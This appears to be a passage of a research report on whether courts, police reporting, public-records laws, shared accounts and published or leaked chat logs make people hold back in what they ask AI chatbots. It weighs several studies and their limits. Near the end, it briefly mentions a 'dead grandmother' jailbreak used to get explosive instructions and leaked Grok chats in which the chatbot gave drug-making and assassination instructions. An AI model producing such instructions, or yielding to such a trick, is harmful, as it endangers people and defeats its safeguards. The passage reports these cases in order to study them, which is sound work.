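Some of the dangers users imagine are real. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, on free accounts and most paid ones. According to OpenAI, its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to store some chats from the preceding months. In January 2026, a district judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the opposing lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

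For more than four months, deleting a chat did not work as users had reason to expect. One user asked the court for permission to intervene to protect his conversations, and the judge refused. His objection shows that he was concerned, but not whether he or anyone else began asking AI for different things.

Cao and colleagues interviewed people between June and August 2025, while the order was in force, and most of them took no precautions. This is only weak evidence that the order had little effect, since many of them may not have heard of it.

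The order became widely known in early June 2025, so OpenAI could run a better test by comparing how often people used temporary chats, and what for, before and after that date. Saved chats would make a good comparison group, since OpenAI kept those anyway. If people asked fewer sensitive questions in temporary chats but not in saved ones, the order would be the likely cause.

### Chats as evidence

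The lawyers who received the 20 million chats were interested in copyright, but a user has more to fear when the opposing side wants to know what he wrote. The Breakdown's *Your chatbot keeps receipts* describes how Bradley Heppner, a finance executive whom prosecutors accused of looting $150 million from a company he led into bankruptcy, asked Claude to help him prepare a defence. In February 2026, federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in United States v. Heppner that Heppner could not withhold these chats from the prosecution.

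Heppner had invoked attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communication between clients and their lawyers out of evidence. Rakoff found that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share data with others, including the authorities. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative, and the answer might have been different if his lawyers had told him to use it. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* points out that privilege already covers many confidential exchanges with people who are not lawyers, if the exchanges are necessary for legal services.

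Another court reached a different result on the same day. A woman in Michigan was suing her former company without a lawyer, and Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ruled that she did not have to hand over her ChatGPT conversations about the case. According to *Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers*, he treated them as work product, or material prepared for a lawsuit. So whether a chat about a legal problem is protected from disclosure may depend on the court, the kind of case and whether a lawyer suggested it.

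By April 2026, law firms were warning clients that prosecutors or opponents in a lawsuit could demand their chats, according to a Reuters report reproduced in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). The report shows that the advice changed, but not that clients followed it. The warnings also mainly reach people who have a lawyer. People who cannot afford one have more reason to ask a chatbot and are less likely to hear about the risk.

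Some people have confided in chatbots even when they had strong reasons to be careful. A young man known as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, claiming that their apps had made him addicted. In October 2024, while the case was under way, he asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* describes how the companies' lawyers put this and more intimate conversations into the public court record. Jonathan Rinderknecht, who was charged over the fire that authorities say led to the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, allegedly asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. DT Next's *Chatbot confessions* notes that he has pleaded not guilty.

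Court cases that use chats as evidence make users look careless, but defendants who worried about prosecution and decided not to ask left no chats for lawyers to find.

The law on police access is also unsettled. US law generally requires the police to get a warrant for the content of emails. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre, argues that the same law should cover chatbot conversations, since courts have long treated search queries as protected content. The digital rights group EFF wants a warrant requirement for chat logs and warns that without privacy protections people would be "chilled" in using AI to learn or seek help. Kaleva's interviews give this prediction some support on abortion, but neither shows how many questions people would stop asking.

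### Reports to the police

A company can also go to the police without waiting for a warrant. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

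*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases and compares what six companies tell users about such reports. The table draws on the researchers' reading of 27 public documents.

| Company | Risks that can lead the company to disclose a chat | Names the police or government as recipient | Promises that a person decides |
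|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Yes | No |
| Meta | Emergencies such as a risk of death; also fraud, rights and property | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; also crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Yes | No |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No | No |
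| xAI | Threats to anyone's personal safety; also rights and property | No | No |

Even OpenAI's narrow wording is not a firm limit, because its general privacy policy still allows it to share data with governments for purposes that include protecting property, and the company does not say which document takes precedence. None of the six companies discloses which facts lead to a report, or whether it tells the user afterwards. OpenAI also says it may report someone who has not stated a target, a weapon or a time.

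A user who wants to vent about a hated boss, or to plot a murder for a novel, cannot tell what is safe to type. Penney's theory of chilling effects predicts that people in this position will keep to what seems socially acceptable. Cheon and colleagues studied documents rather than users, so they did not test whether this happens. The closest evidence they cite comes from medicine, where fear of forced intervention can lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, but a suicidal user who doesn't know this may still hold back.

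The effect on misuse is just as uncertain. In the Florida case, the risk of being reported did not stop one person from typing a threat, but we can't tell from that case how many others kept quiet or moved to a model on their own computer.

### Officials' chats under public-records laws

The public may also be able to read government staff's chat logs, because many countries let people demand official records. In March 2025, the magazine New Scientist published questions that Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, after obtaining them through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. In August 2025, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX reported on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from Everett and Bellingham, two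 cities in Washington State. Officials there had used it for work including emails to residents, speeches and policy documents.

Kyle's questions were not improper, but a technology minister may not want voters to know that he had to look up digital inclusion. If officials stop making legitimate but sensitive requests like his, the public gains nothing and may get worse-informed decisions. But the prospect of publication might also discourage an official from asking a chatbot to help mislead residents or favour a contractor.

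The published logs cannot show whether officials were already holding back, but later logs could show a change. Records laws let outsiders obtain the wording of individual requests to AI, with names and dates, which AI companies do not publish. A researcher could compare the same officials' logs from the year before and the year after the first release, and also compare them with logs from cities that had not yet received a records request of this kind. If awkward questions became rarer only where journalists had published the logs, publication would probably be the reason. But officials might still be asking those questions on their own phones, through private accounts whose logs are much harder to obtain through a records request.

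## People who share one chatbot account

People who share a chatbot account can open each other's chats with a click. OpenAI's terms of service forbid sharing an account, but many people do it, often to save money on a subscription that costs about $20 a month.

Song and colleagues surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared an AI account, usually for ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 sharers. Of those surveyed, 92% shared with people they knew and 8% with strangers. Family was the most common group (45%), followed by friends (26%) and co-workers (23%), and respondents could name more than one group. The average account had about three users, although a fifth of respondents didn't know how many people were using theirs.

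### What a chat history reveals

People were sharing film subscriptions long before chatbots. In *I Might be Using His...But It is Also Mine!*, Song, You and Lee (2021) surveyed 160 Korean users of Netflix and similar services and interviewed 31. These services give each viewer a separate profile. Anyone with the password can open any profile, but some interviewees did not know they could see what the others were watching.

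ChatGPT has no separate profiles for people who share an account. Everyone sees the same list of recent chats, each with a short title, so people notice what others are asking without looking for it.

A viewing history shows what somebody watched and when. A chat log can also show why they asked something, what they had already tried and how they felt about it. Song and colleagues call these details "cognitive traces". One interviewee, a mother, read what her child had written to the chatbot after a scolding and wished she hadn't. Another learned that her brother had gastroenteritis and was glad to know. A third had asked the chatbot, after a fight with their girlfriend, whether she was at fault. She read the question and wanted to know why it was worded that way.

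Sharing a chatbot account differs only in degree from sharing a Netflix account, where some users avoid certain shows because others might see their viewing history. A typed question about whose fault an argument was is much harder to explain innocently than a show's title.

### Four kinds of sharing

Song and colleagues sort shared accounts by whether the account's owner also uses it and whether the users split the fee.

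| Kind | Owner uses it | Users split the fee | Typical users | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned-casual | Yes | No | Two to four relatives or friends | Mostly unspoken; the owner sometimes sets limits |
| Ownerless-casual | No | No | Five to thirty employees of a company that pays | Written policies that managers rarely enforce |
| Owned-split | Yes | Yes | Friends, colleagues or acquaintances | A few rules in a group chat, the rest unspoken |
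| Ownerless-split | No | Yes | Three to six strangers | Newcomers copy what the others do |

In the last kind of group, a commercial platform such as Gamsgo brings the users together, collects the money and sends out the login details. The users cannot contact each other. One user worked out the group's rules by noticing that the other five had each created a folder, and then did the same.

### Rules against looking

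The survey included open questions about rules for using the account. Song and colleagues divided the answers into 91 statements, of which 57 (63%) were about privacy, such as not reading other people's chats. Another 22 were about leaving other people's work alone, and 12 were about access, such as not logging in at the same time. Because these figures count statements, the share of people who had a privacy rule may not be 63%.

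Some respondents made privacy the responsibility of the person asking, saying that anyone who asks a sensitive question should delete it. That advice makes sense only if others are likely to look. Other respondents gave a privacy rule but added that it was just their own idea. People sharing an account could also disagree about the rule. In one married couple, one spouse said they could look at each other's chats, and the other said even spouses should respect each other's privacy.

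Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted reading other people's chats. Some had only clicked on one by accident, and Song and colleagues do not report how many looked on purpose. Those who looked on purpose were curious, wanted to check on a particular person, wanted to see whether the account was busy, or hoped to learn how others wrote prompts. One called it "almost voyeuristic". One account owner had told the others not to look and was sure that they did, but also checked how a younger sister was using the account.

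A rule against reading each other's chats is hard to enforce because reading a chat often leaves no trace, and checking whether others follow the rule can mean opening their chats. People who read someone else's chats also learn how easily others could read theirs. One interviewee said it felt like looking into a mirror. Most of these interviewees knew from their own behaviour that people who share an account look at each other's chats, whereas the Wikipedia readers of 2013 had to guess whether anyone was interested in what they read.

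### What people did about being readable

Some people who shared an account avoided whole topics. One interviewee had seen colleagues ask ChatGPT about personal worries and personality types, but deliberately asked about neither on an account shared with siblings and acquaintances. The person mentioned in the first section who gave up on a fortune reading had some reason to be careful, since colleagues who shared another account found a fortune-telling request there, joked about it and imitated it.

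Others asked but changed the wording. One participant felt "less free" because co-users could see every detail, and tried to write more formally and politely. Being polite probably changes the answer little, but leaving out sensitive details, as other participants did, can make it less useful.

A third response was to edit chats or delete them, though deleting a chat helps only if nobody else has read it yet. One woman, who led a team at work, deleted all her chats. She thought some colleagues might conclude from them that "she only works" and others that "she doesn't even know this". (A later section covers what employees hide from employers.)

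Some people displaced their private questions to temporary chats or to a separate free account, although free accounts have tighter limits than the subscription.

Finally, some people wanted others to see their chats. They left conversations in the account that made them look diligent or knowledgeable, or that others could reuse. One said they partly wanted others to look because "maybe it'll rub off in a good way". Users did sometimes learn from each other's chats. Another interviewee used to ask the chatbot just to shorten a text, but began asking for a cut of 30% or 50% after seeing a co-user specify exact lengths.

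The team leader who deleted everything also kept a free account for personal matters and polished the English in her requests for conversation practice. Song and colleagues do not count how many interviewees responded in each of these three ways, so their study shows the range of responses but not which is most common.

People who share an account can also ask fewer questions for reasons unrelated to fear. One interviewee liked being able to find an answer in somebody else's chat without asking. If a researcher counted only the requests on a shared account, it would look as if fear had deterred people from asking.

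On 20 October 2026, OpenAI began introducing locked chats, another way for ChatGPT users to hide a conversation. Locked chats disappear from the normal history and open with a four-digit PIN. Tronco (2026) explains in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that they are meant for people who share a screen or a device. They offer less to people who share an account, because the PIN belongs to the account, according to OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*. A brother and sister with one login would presumably have to share the PIN too, or one of them would control it. The sidebar may still show a folder named "Locked chats", so a curious sibling could see that something is hidden. Resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes every locked chat on the account.

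### Friends and strangers as watchers

One interviewee's friend suggested that four of them share an account because they trusted each other, but the interviewee decided that strangers would be better. With close friends, this person became "more self-conscious, almost shy". Another interviewee felt more comfortable sharing with their brother's work acquaintance than with their brother. This interviewee had laughed at their mother's repeated attempts to turn family photos into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and so knew how entertaining a relative's chats can be.

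One interviewee in the film-streaming study by Song and colleagues chose to share an account with strangers, partly so that friends and co-workers would not see what he or she watched. The interviewee also disliked having to chase acquaintances for their share of the fee.

This preference seems to contradict the usual finding that people confide more in friends. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) summarises research in which people tell strangers less because they don't trust them, but often open up to strangers online when they are anonymous. Anonymity probably matters more than unfamiliarity. Strangers can have the opposite effect in person. In a 2019 study by Heloisa Candello and colleagues that Song and colleagues cite, people using a chatbot in a public space joked and showed off with friends nearby but stayed formal around strangers.

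People also hide different things depending on who is watching. In the Korean interviews, people who shared an account with family or friends for free were especially careful about trivial personal details, while those who split the fee worried more about leaks of personal data. A friend can tease you about a fortune reading, but a stranger can do little with it unless the chat includes your name and date of birth. Even the interviewee who preferred sharing with strangers worried about what they might see.

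Alzahrani and Sharma (2026), in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, collected posts about AI from Reddit and X and interviewed 31 people in Saudi Arabia: eight children and teenagers, 13 parents and ten teachers. One X user who had bought access to a shared account found medical information and a girl's photos in its history. The user assumed she didn't know anyone else was on the account. If so, being watched could not have made her hold back, and the stranger learned more about her than a careful user would have revealed.

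Within families, the person watching may also have power over the person being watched. One Saudi parent learned from a child's chats that friends were bullying the child. Another child was uneasy about parents reading the history and thought ChatGPT shouldn't save chats that might contain "personal stuff". If that unease kept a child from asking about bullying, the child would miss out on advice and the parents might not learn of the problem. The researchers may have seen a similar effect in their first interview, which they held with a parent and child together. The child's answers mirrored the parent's, so they interviewed the other parents and children separately.

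People therefore seem to care most about being watched when the watcher knows who made the request and will see that person again. But the evidence that people prefer strangers is thin. Song and colleagues do not report how many people would rather share with strangers, and the 92% who share with people they know may do so because they trust them, live with them or find it convenient.

### How much the interviews can prove

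Nobody checked what participants said against their chats. People may have played down their snooping, which makes the 30 out of 36 more striking, but they may also have exaggerated how carefully they wrote. Some of the questions were leading. For example, the interviewers asked whether participants had ever thought, "Someone might read this later, so I should write it better". A person who had barely considered the matter might agree.

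The researchers recruited survey respondents through their own contacts, social media and university forums. Twenty interviewees came from the survey and 16 through referrals. The married couple shared an account, so the 36 interviewees represent fewer than 36 groups. The most worried people are probably missing, as in the studies of chatbot users in the previous section, because anyone very uncomfortable with a sister or colleague reading their chats presumably pays for their own account.

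Song and colleagues studied only people in South Korea, which they describe as a collectivist society. The Saudi interviews suggest that tension over shared histories also occurs outside Korea. But Alzahrani and Sharma also recruited through contacts, and because they were studying children's safety, they did not measure how sharing an account changed what people asked.

The most serious weakness is that Song and colleagues did not compare shared use with the same people's private use. The interviewee who avoided personal worries and personality tests on the shared account added, "Even if I weren't sharing, I probably still wouldn't", so the co-users may not have affected what this person asked. The team leader's separate account is better evidence, because she chose to ask personal questions where her colleagues couldn't read them.

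With participants' consent, researchers could give a random half of the people on shared accounts a private account for a month, then compare what the two groups asked across all their accounts. If the group with private accounts asked more personal questions, the extra ones would be requests that sharing had suppressed. If both groups asked the same number, but people with private accounts moved their personal questions there, sharing would have affected only where people asked them.

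The study has little bearing on misuse. Participants described hiding lawful requests about their worries, their fortunes or gaps in their knowledge, and the interviews did not ask about harmful requests. Somebody who wanted help with stalking a former partner might well hesitate to ask if a sister could read the request. But a shared account also makes it harder to identify who asked, and one participant complained that "you can't tell who did what". In a group of six strangers, that uncertainty might protect someone with bad intentions as well as someone with an embarrassing illness.

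## Published and leaked chat logs compared with private ones

The South Koreans who shared accounts described their own behaviour, but large collections of real chats show what people typed. Users in some collections could know beforehand that strangers would read their chats, while users in others had little reason to expect it. If an audience makes people behave better, the first group's chats should contain less offensive material. The best-known collection from that group contains more, probably because its free chatbot attracted unusual users.

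### What users knew when they typed

WildChat is a collection of conversations with a chatbot that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, was free and required no account. In exchange, before typing anything, visitors had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their chats, then confirm a second message. The researchers published the conversations with each user's country and a scrambled version of their IP address. Anyone who read the agreement knew that strangers might see the chat, but no account connected it to a name.

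*ShareChat* searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for links that people had created with the share buttons of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Most of these users presumably typed in private and decided to share afterwards, although some may have planned to from the start.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used donated chat histories instead. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers paid 300 ChatGPT users, half of them in the United States, $5 each to request and donate their chat histories. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The collection, InVivoGPT, goes back to December 2022, but the researchers began collecting in July 2025, so participants had typed most of it before they could have heard of the study.

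Microsoft can also study its own chatbot logs, which users neither published nor donated. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared Bing Copilot conversations from April to September 2024 with those in WildChat.

| Collection | Likely readers, as far as users knew | Who chose the chats | Conversations | Exchanges per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Anyone, but without the user's name | Nobody; the site recorded everything | 4.7 million | 1.7 |
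| ShareChat | Usually only the company | The user, one chat at a time | 142,808 | 4.6 |
| InVivoGPT | Only the company | The user, as a whole history | 138,231 | 6.0 |
| Bing Copilot | Only the company | Microsoft researchers, at random | 175,061 | about 2.3 |

An exchange is one message from the user and the reply. (Hicke and Tomlinson count messages, so the Copilot figure is half of their average.)

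InVivoGPT and the Copilot logs come closest to private use. InVivoGPT's participants sold their whole chat histories for a few dollars, so they are probably less worried about privacy than most people, and they could have deleted embarrassing chats before requesting the file. The Copilot logs avoid both problems because Microsoft sampled them at random, but outsiders cannot check the results because the company cannot release the chats.

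### Longer private chats

About 95% of WildChat users held only one conversation. For a fairer comparison, Karnam and colleagues looked for WildChat users who met the same conditions as their own participants. They found 837 among 2.6 million and drew 300 at random. These frequent users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 in InVivoGPT. Their conversations lasted an average of 0.4 hours from beginning to end, compared with 16.6 hours, and they were active over 333 days, compared with 714.

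Karnam and colleagues warn that people in WildChat may have behaved differently because they knew they were being recorded. But the gap in conversation length is poor evidence of an observer effect, because the Copilot users also typed in private and their conversations were short. Even in a second Copilot sample that favours frequent users, conversations averaged only 3.0 exchanges. Conversation length differs more between the two private collections than between Copilot and WildChat.

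Differences between the products are a more likely explanation. ChatGPT keeps a history, so someone can return to yesterday's conversation about a rash, which is harder on a site without accounts. Bing Copilot is part of a search engine, and 62% of requests to it at the start of the study period were simple look-ups.

### Different topics and different users

Hicke and Tomlinson used a language model to sort conversations into 30 subject areas. The table shows some of these areas for occasional users (active on ten days or fewer) and frequent users (active on 26 or more).

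| Share of conversations | Copilot, occasional | Copilot, frequent | WildChat, occasional | WildChat, frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Among occasional users, creative writing was six times as common in WildChat as in Copilot, and travel was one-fifth as common. Differences in who uses each service explain this pattern much better than fear of publication, which might stop people asking about an illness but would be unlikely to stop them asking about hotels. Someone planning a holiday may already have Bing open, while people who find free access to GPT-4 on a website for developers are likely to be programmers, or people who want a lot of text without paying for it.

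Hicke and Tomlinson reach a similar conclusion using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. WildChat's mix of topics is closer to that of Copilot's frequent users (0.19) than to that of its occasional users (0.28). Some WildChat users sent large numbers of prompts built from the same template, for instance to translate text, rather than holding conversations. This traffic grew so much that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded all WildChat data from September 2024 onwards.

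A few heavy users also strongly affect the totals. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that over a third of more than 500,000 English WildChat conversations involved writing fiction, including fan fiction and erotica. One person returned more than 30 times to a story about a news editor who travels to 1994 to prevent her parents' forced marriage. An earlier analysis found that story writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but not in a sample limited to one conversation per IP address. The share of conversations that contain fiction is therefore a poor measure of how many people asked for it.

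### More offensive material where users expected readers

*ShareChat* reports that OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects material such as hate, threats and sexual content, flagged 2.9% of user messages in its own collection and 6.05% in WildChat. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in advance, yet their messages were flagged about twice as often as those of ShareChat's users, who mostly decided later. The mix of chatbots does not explain the gap, since the rate for ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations alone was 2.8%.

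The tool flagged 3.08% of user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website for trying out chatbots, where users also agreed to the release of their chats. The two collections whose users had advance notice differ far more from each other than LMSYS-Chat-1M differs from ShareChat. Something other than advance notice must therefore account for much of the variation, and the results don't mean that an audience makes people behave worse.

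Flagged messages are often not misuse. An erotic story about two invented adults harms nobody, and this report usually counts a request for one as legitimate but sensitive. Erotic fiction probably accounts for much of WildChat's high rate. The measurements are also rough, as one detector flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and a second flagged 4.1%.

The differences between the logs look most like a chilling effect on the topic of health. Health was the main subject of 10.1% of conversations in InVivoGPT, whose users typed in private, but came up in 4.1% of a sample from WildChat. But the two studies used different categories and cover different years. In InVivoGPT, the share of conversations about health was a third higher with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, than with GPT-3.5, and the WildChat sample is from the earlier period. Adjusting for the difference in years would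 narrow the gap but probably not close it. Some people may have kept health questions off a public site, or a site full of programmers and storytellers may have had fewer users with health questions to ask.

### Personal and sexual material in chats meant for publication

People who agreed to have their chats published still typed things that most people would not want strangers to read. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English WildChat conversations, each from a different internet address. An automatic detector found personal data in more than 70% of queries, even though WildChat's creators had tried to remove such data. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive subject that the detector was not built to notice, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, and another wrote about feeling lonely during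 their parents' divorce.

The 70% figure overstates how much people revealed about themselves. The detector counted the names of companies and fictional characters, and sometimes mistook computer code for a web address. Every string it labelled as an international bank account number was something else, usually a key for accessing an online service, which its owner should also have kept secret. Some of the disclosures were real, including a passport number.

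Mireshghallah and colleagues also ran the detector on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to share, and found a similar mix of personal data. Agreeing to publication beforehand had no obvious effect on the kinds of detail people included.

There are at least three possible reasons why people typed such things on a site that had told them it would publish them.

- Anonymity: WildChat had no accounts, so a user could assume that no reader would know who had asked for an erotic story. As the previous section found, people seem to mind a watcher most when the watcher knows them.
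- Inattention: people may have clicked through the agreement to reach the chatbot and then forgotten about it. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that the chats cannot show whether users thought of themselves as talking to the tool, to OpenAI or to the researchers.
- Having little to lose: a free chatbot may be worth more to some people than the privacy of a story or a homework question. They may also have wanted to hide from OpenAI. Requests reached OpenAI through the researchers' site, so someone who wanted erotica or tried to break the model's rules did not risk a ban on their own account.

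Anonymity is a plausible explanation for the erotica, but not for the passport number, which identifies its owner to anyone who reads it, or for an email, pasted in for editing, that named a business contact and the terms the contact had just accepted. Users seem to have shared these details through inattention. Personal data was also detected in about half of the translation requests, perhaps because people paste in whole documents without considering what else they contain.

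If some users did go to WildChat to avoid OpenAI, they went because nobody there could punish them, even though far more people could read their chats.

Anonymity does not always lead people to make sensitive requests. The French comparison site described in the first section also requires no account and may publish prompts, but its operators say it receives too few sensitive requests. Visitors may be more careful because the French state runs the site, or the site may attract people who have less to confide.

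To separate these explanations, the operators of a site like WildChat could show a random half of visitors a reminder above the text box that their chat will be published. This should reduce the effect of inattention. If the reminded visitors typed fewer names and passport numbers but just as much erotica, that would suggest that people who typed personal details had forgotten their chats would be published, while people who typed erotica did not mind.

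### Private links that search engines found

People who create a link to a chat often want to send it to one friend or colleague. In 2025 and 2026, anyone could find many of these chats through search engines.

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to a conversation could tick a box that let search engines list it. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* notes that this took two deliberate steps, choosing a chat to share and then ticking the box. Many people seem not to have understood the second step. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, who called the option a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. OpenAI had removed it by 3 August. Fortune (2025) reported more than 4,500 listed chats, some highly personal, but Fortune (2026) reported almost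 100,000.

Later that August, Forbes reported that Google had listed about 370,000 conversations with Grok. According to Cyber Daily's *370k Grok AI chats leaked after being indexed on Google* (2025), users who pressed "share" did not know that Google would list their chats. In one conversation that Fortune reviewed, Grok explained how to make an illegal drug. In another, it gave detailed instructions for assassinating Elon Musk, whose company made Grok. In July 2026, shared chats with Anthropic's Claude also appeared in Google's results.

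Storyboard18's *Thousands of Grok chats now visible on Google search* (2025) mentions a similar incident at Meta. Its AI app had a public feed called Discover, where users could post their chats. In June 2025, journalists found medical and legal questions there from people who apparently didn't realise strangers could read them.

These accidental leaks reveal private use that WildChat cannot. A Grok user who shared a chat with one friend had usually typed it with no audience except xAI, then considered only whether the friend should see it. The assassination instructions show that people make rule-breaking requests in private and sometimes keep the link or pass it on. They don't show how common this is, because journalists pick out the most striking examples.

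### Passwords and addresses in shared chats

In *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues measured how often shared chats contain private data. In August 2025, shortly after the ChatGPT exposure, they collected conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot that search engines had listed or web archives had saved. They removed the chatbots' answers, replaced obvious identifiers such as email addresses with placeholders, and used a language model running on their own computer to look for 44 kinds of private information. The method's results matched expert judgements 77.5% of the time.

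Of 100,342 conversations, 8,131 (8.1%) contained private data. The model found 9,623 privacy problems and rated about three-quarters of them as low-risk, such as a mention of the user's city. It rated 247 as critical, a category that includes working passwords and identifiable people's health records. Addresses and other locations were the most common type of private data.

The rate was 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot, although the Copilot figure comes from only 2,571 conversations. All three groups of users had created public links, so the audience cannot explain a fivefold difference. People may use Copilot more for letters and other documents that contain names and addresses.

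Conversations above 15,000 characters were 2.5 times as likely as short ones to contain private data, and 60% of the disclosures in them came in the last quarter of the conversation, compared with the 25% expected if they were evenly spread. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users think less about privacy as a conversation goes on. Another possible explanation is that people discuss a job application in general terms at first and add their name and address when the letter is nearly finished.

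Either way, a user who decides whether to share a long chat by glancing at the beginning will miss most of the private details. People may therefore filter out embarrassing topics quite well and still publish their address. The 250 problems involving passwords, access keys and similar data support this, because hardly anyone would knowingly publish a password.

Mollaeefar and colleagues argue that 8% is a lower bound for chatbot use in general, since people shared only conversations they considered suitable. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of the donated InVivoGPT conversations, which seems to confirm this, but much of the difference could come from the definitions. The 35% includes personal opinions and feelings as well as details about family and friends, while the study of shared chats did not count political views, religion or sexual orientation as separate categories.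 The figure for WildChat was above 70% with the broad detector in *Trust No Bot*. Because the definitions differ, these three figures don't establish that people reveal the most where they have agreed to publication.

### Whether the exposures changed what people asked

The exposures of 2025 could have reduced sharing, sensitive requests, or both. They affected only chats that someone had shared, so a user who understood the news could keep asking the same questions and just stop sharing the chats. A user who read only a headline about private chats on Google might become more careful about every question.

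People may not have stopped sharing their conversations. *sharetrawl* (2026), a weekly updated collection of 244,484 published conversations, contains 85,604 from 2025 and 104,778 from 2026 up to early September. But its maintainers date some conversations by when they found them instead of when the user typed them, and many older ChatGPT links no longer work. The rise may therefore reflect the search for links more than users' behaviour.

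The donated histories show that people were confiding more in ChatGPT up to the summer of 2025. By mid-2025, most participants were revealing some personal data, and the kinds of data had become more varied. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion in at least one exchange in a given month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70%. Because confiding had been rising strongly, even a levelling off after August 2025 could be a sign that the exposures had made people more cautious.

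InVivoGPT could be used to test properly for a chilling effect, because the analysis runs until October 2025 and follows the same people throughout. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users as a group wrote increasingly complex messages during 2024, but individual users changed only about a third as much, because most of the trend came from newcomers with different habits. Similarly, if researchers only compared all ChatGPT requests before and after the exposures, the arrival of many new users could hide a chilling effect or create the appearance of one.

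Individual users in that study made largely the same kinds of request from their first days onwards, which is also a reason to expect little change. However, nothing as alarming as the exposures happened to them in the period the study covers, which may be why their habits stayed stable.

### Testing Knostic's claim that visible chats are well behaved

The first section discussed an article on Knostic's website about 13,455 published conversations, of which 99.06% contained no violation. The full report, *An Analysis of the Uses and Risks of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Aharon, 2025), attributes the low rate of violations to "impression management", people's wish to look intelligent and responsible to others, and to the chatbots' own safeguards. Knostic sells security software to companies that use AI, so it benefits commercially if people believe that oversight makes AI use safer. This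 is a reason to check what the figures depend on rather than dismiss them.

Aharon uses "self-censorship" for both holding back while typing and leaving out embarrassing chats when publishing. Only holding back would mean that visibility prevents misuse, as the first section explained.

Simple arithmetic shows how much selection it would take to produce Aharon's figure. Let p be the share of misuse among private chats, and let k be how likely a user is to publish such a chat compared with any other. Then:

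Misuse among published chats = p·k / (p·k + 1 − p)

Suppose that 6% of private chats are misuse (an invented figure) and that people publish those chats 15% as often as others. Misuse would then make up 0.95% of published chats, almost exactly the 0.94% that Aharon reports, even if being watched had no effect on what people asked.

If k is above 1, published logs overstate misuse instead. *sharetrawl* notes that people share what is funny or outrageous as well as what is impressive. Someone who gets a chatbot to say something appalling may be especially keen to share it. If people published misuse twice as often as other chats, the same 6% would become 11% of published chats.

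The rate also depends on the method used to find violations. In *sharetrawl*, language models classified 6.15% of 243,997 published conversations as harmful, more than six times Aharon's rate. The figure was 4.13% for ChatGPT and 10.37% for Grok. Such a large difference between sets of published chats suggests that visibility alone does not keep chats clean. But the labels are broad. About 84% of the harmful conversations fell at least partly under misinformation, and the classification covered the chatbot's answers as well as the user's questions. A more permissive chatbot can therefore have a higher rate even if its users ask for the same things.

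The figures for jailbreaks, attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, are easier to compare. Aharon found one jailbreak among 13,455 conversations. In it, the user asked a supposed dead grandmother to explain how to make an explosive. *sharetrawl* lists 1,173 jailbreaks, equivalent to about 65 in a collection of Aharon's size. Aharon searched with about 15 text patterns based on known tricks, so the search could have missed attempts worded differently. The *sharetrawl* labels could also be wrong, since no human checked them.

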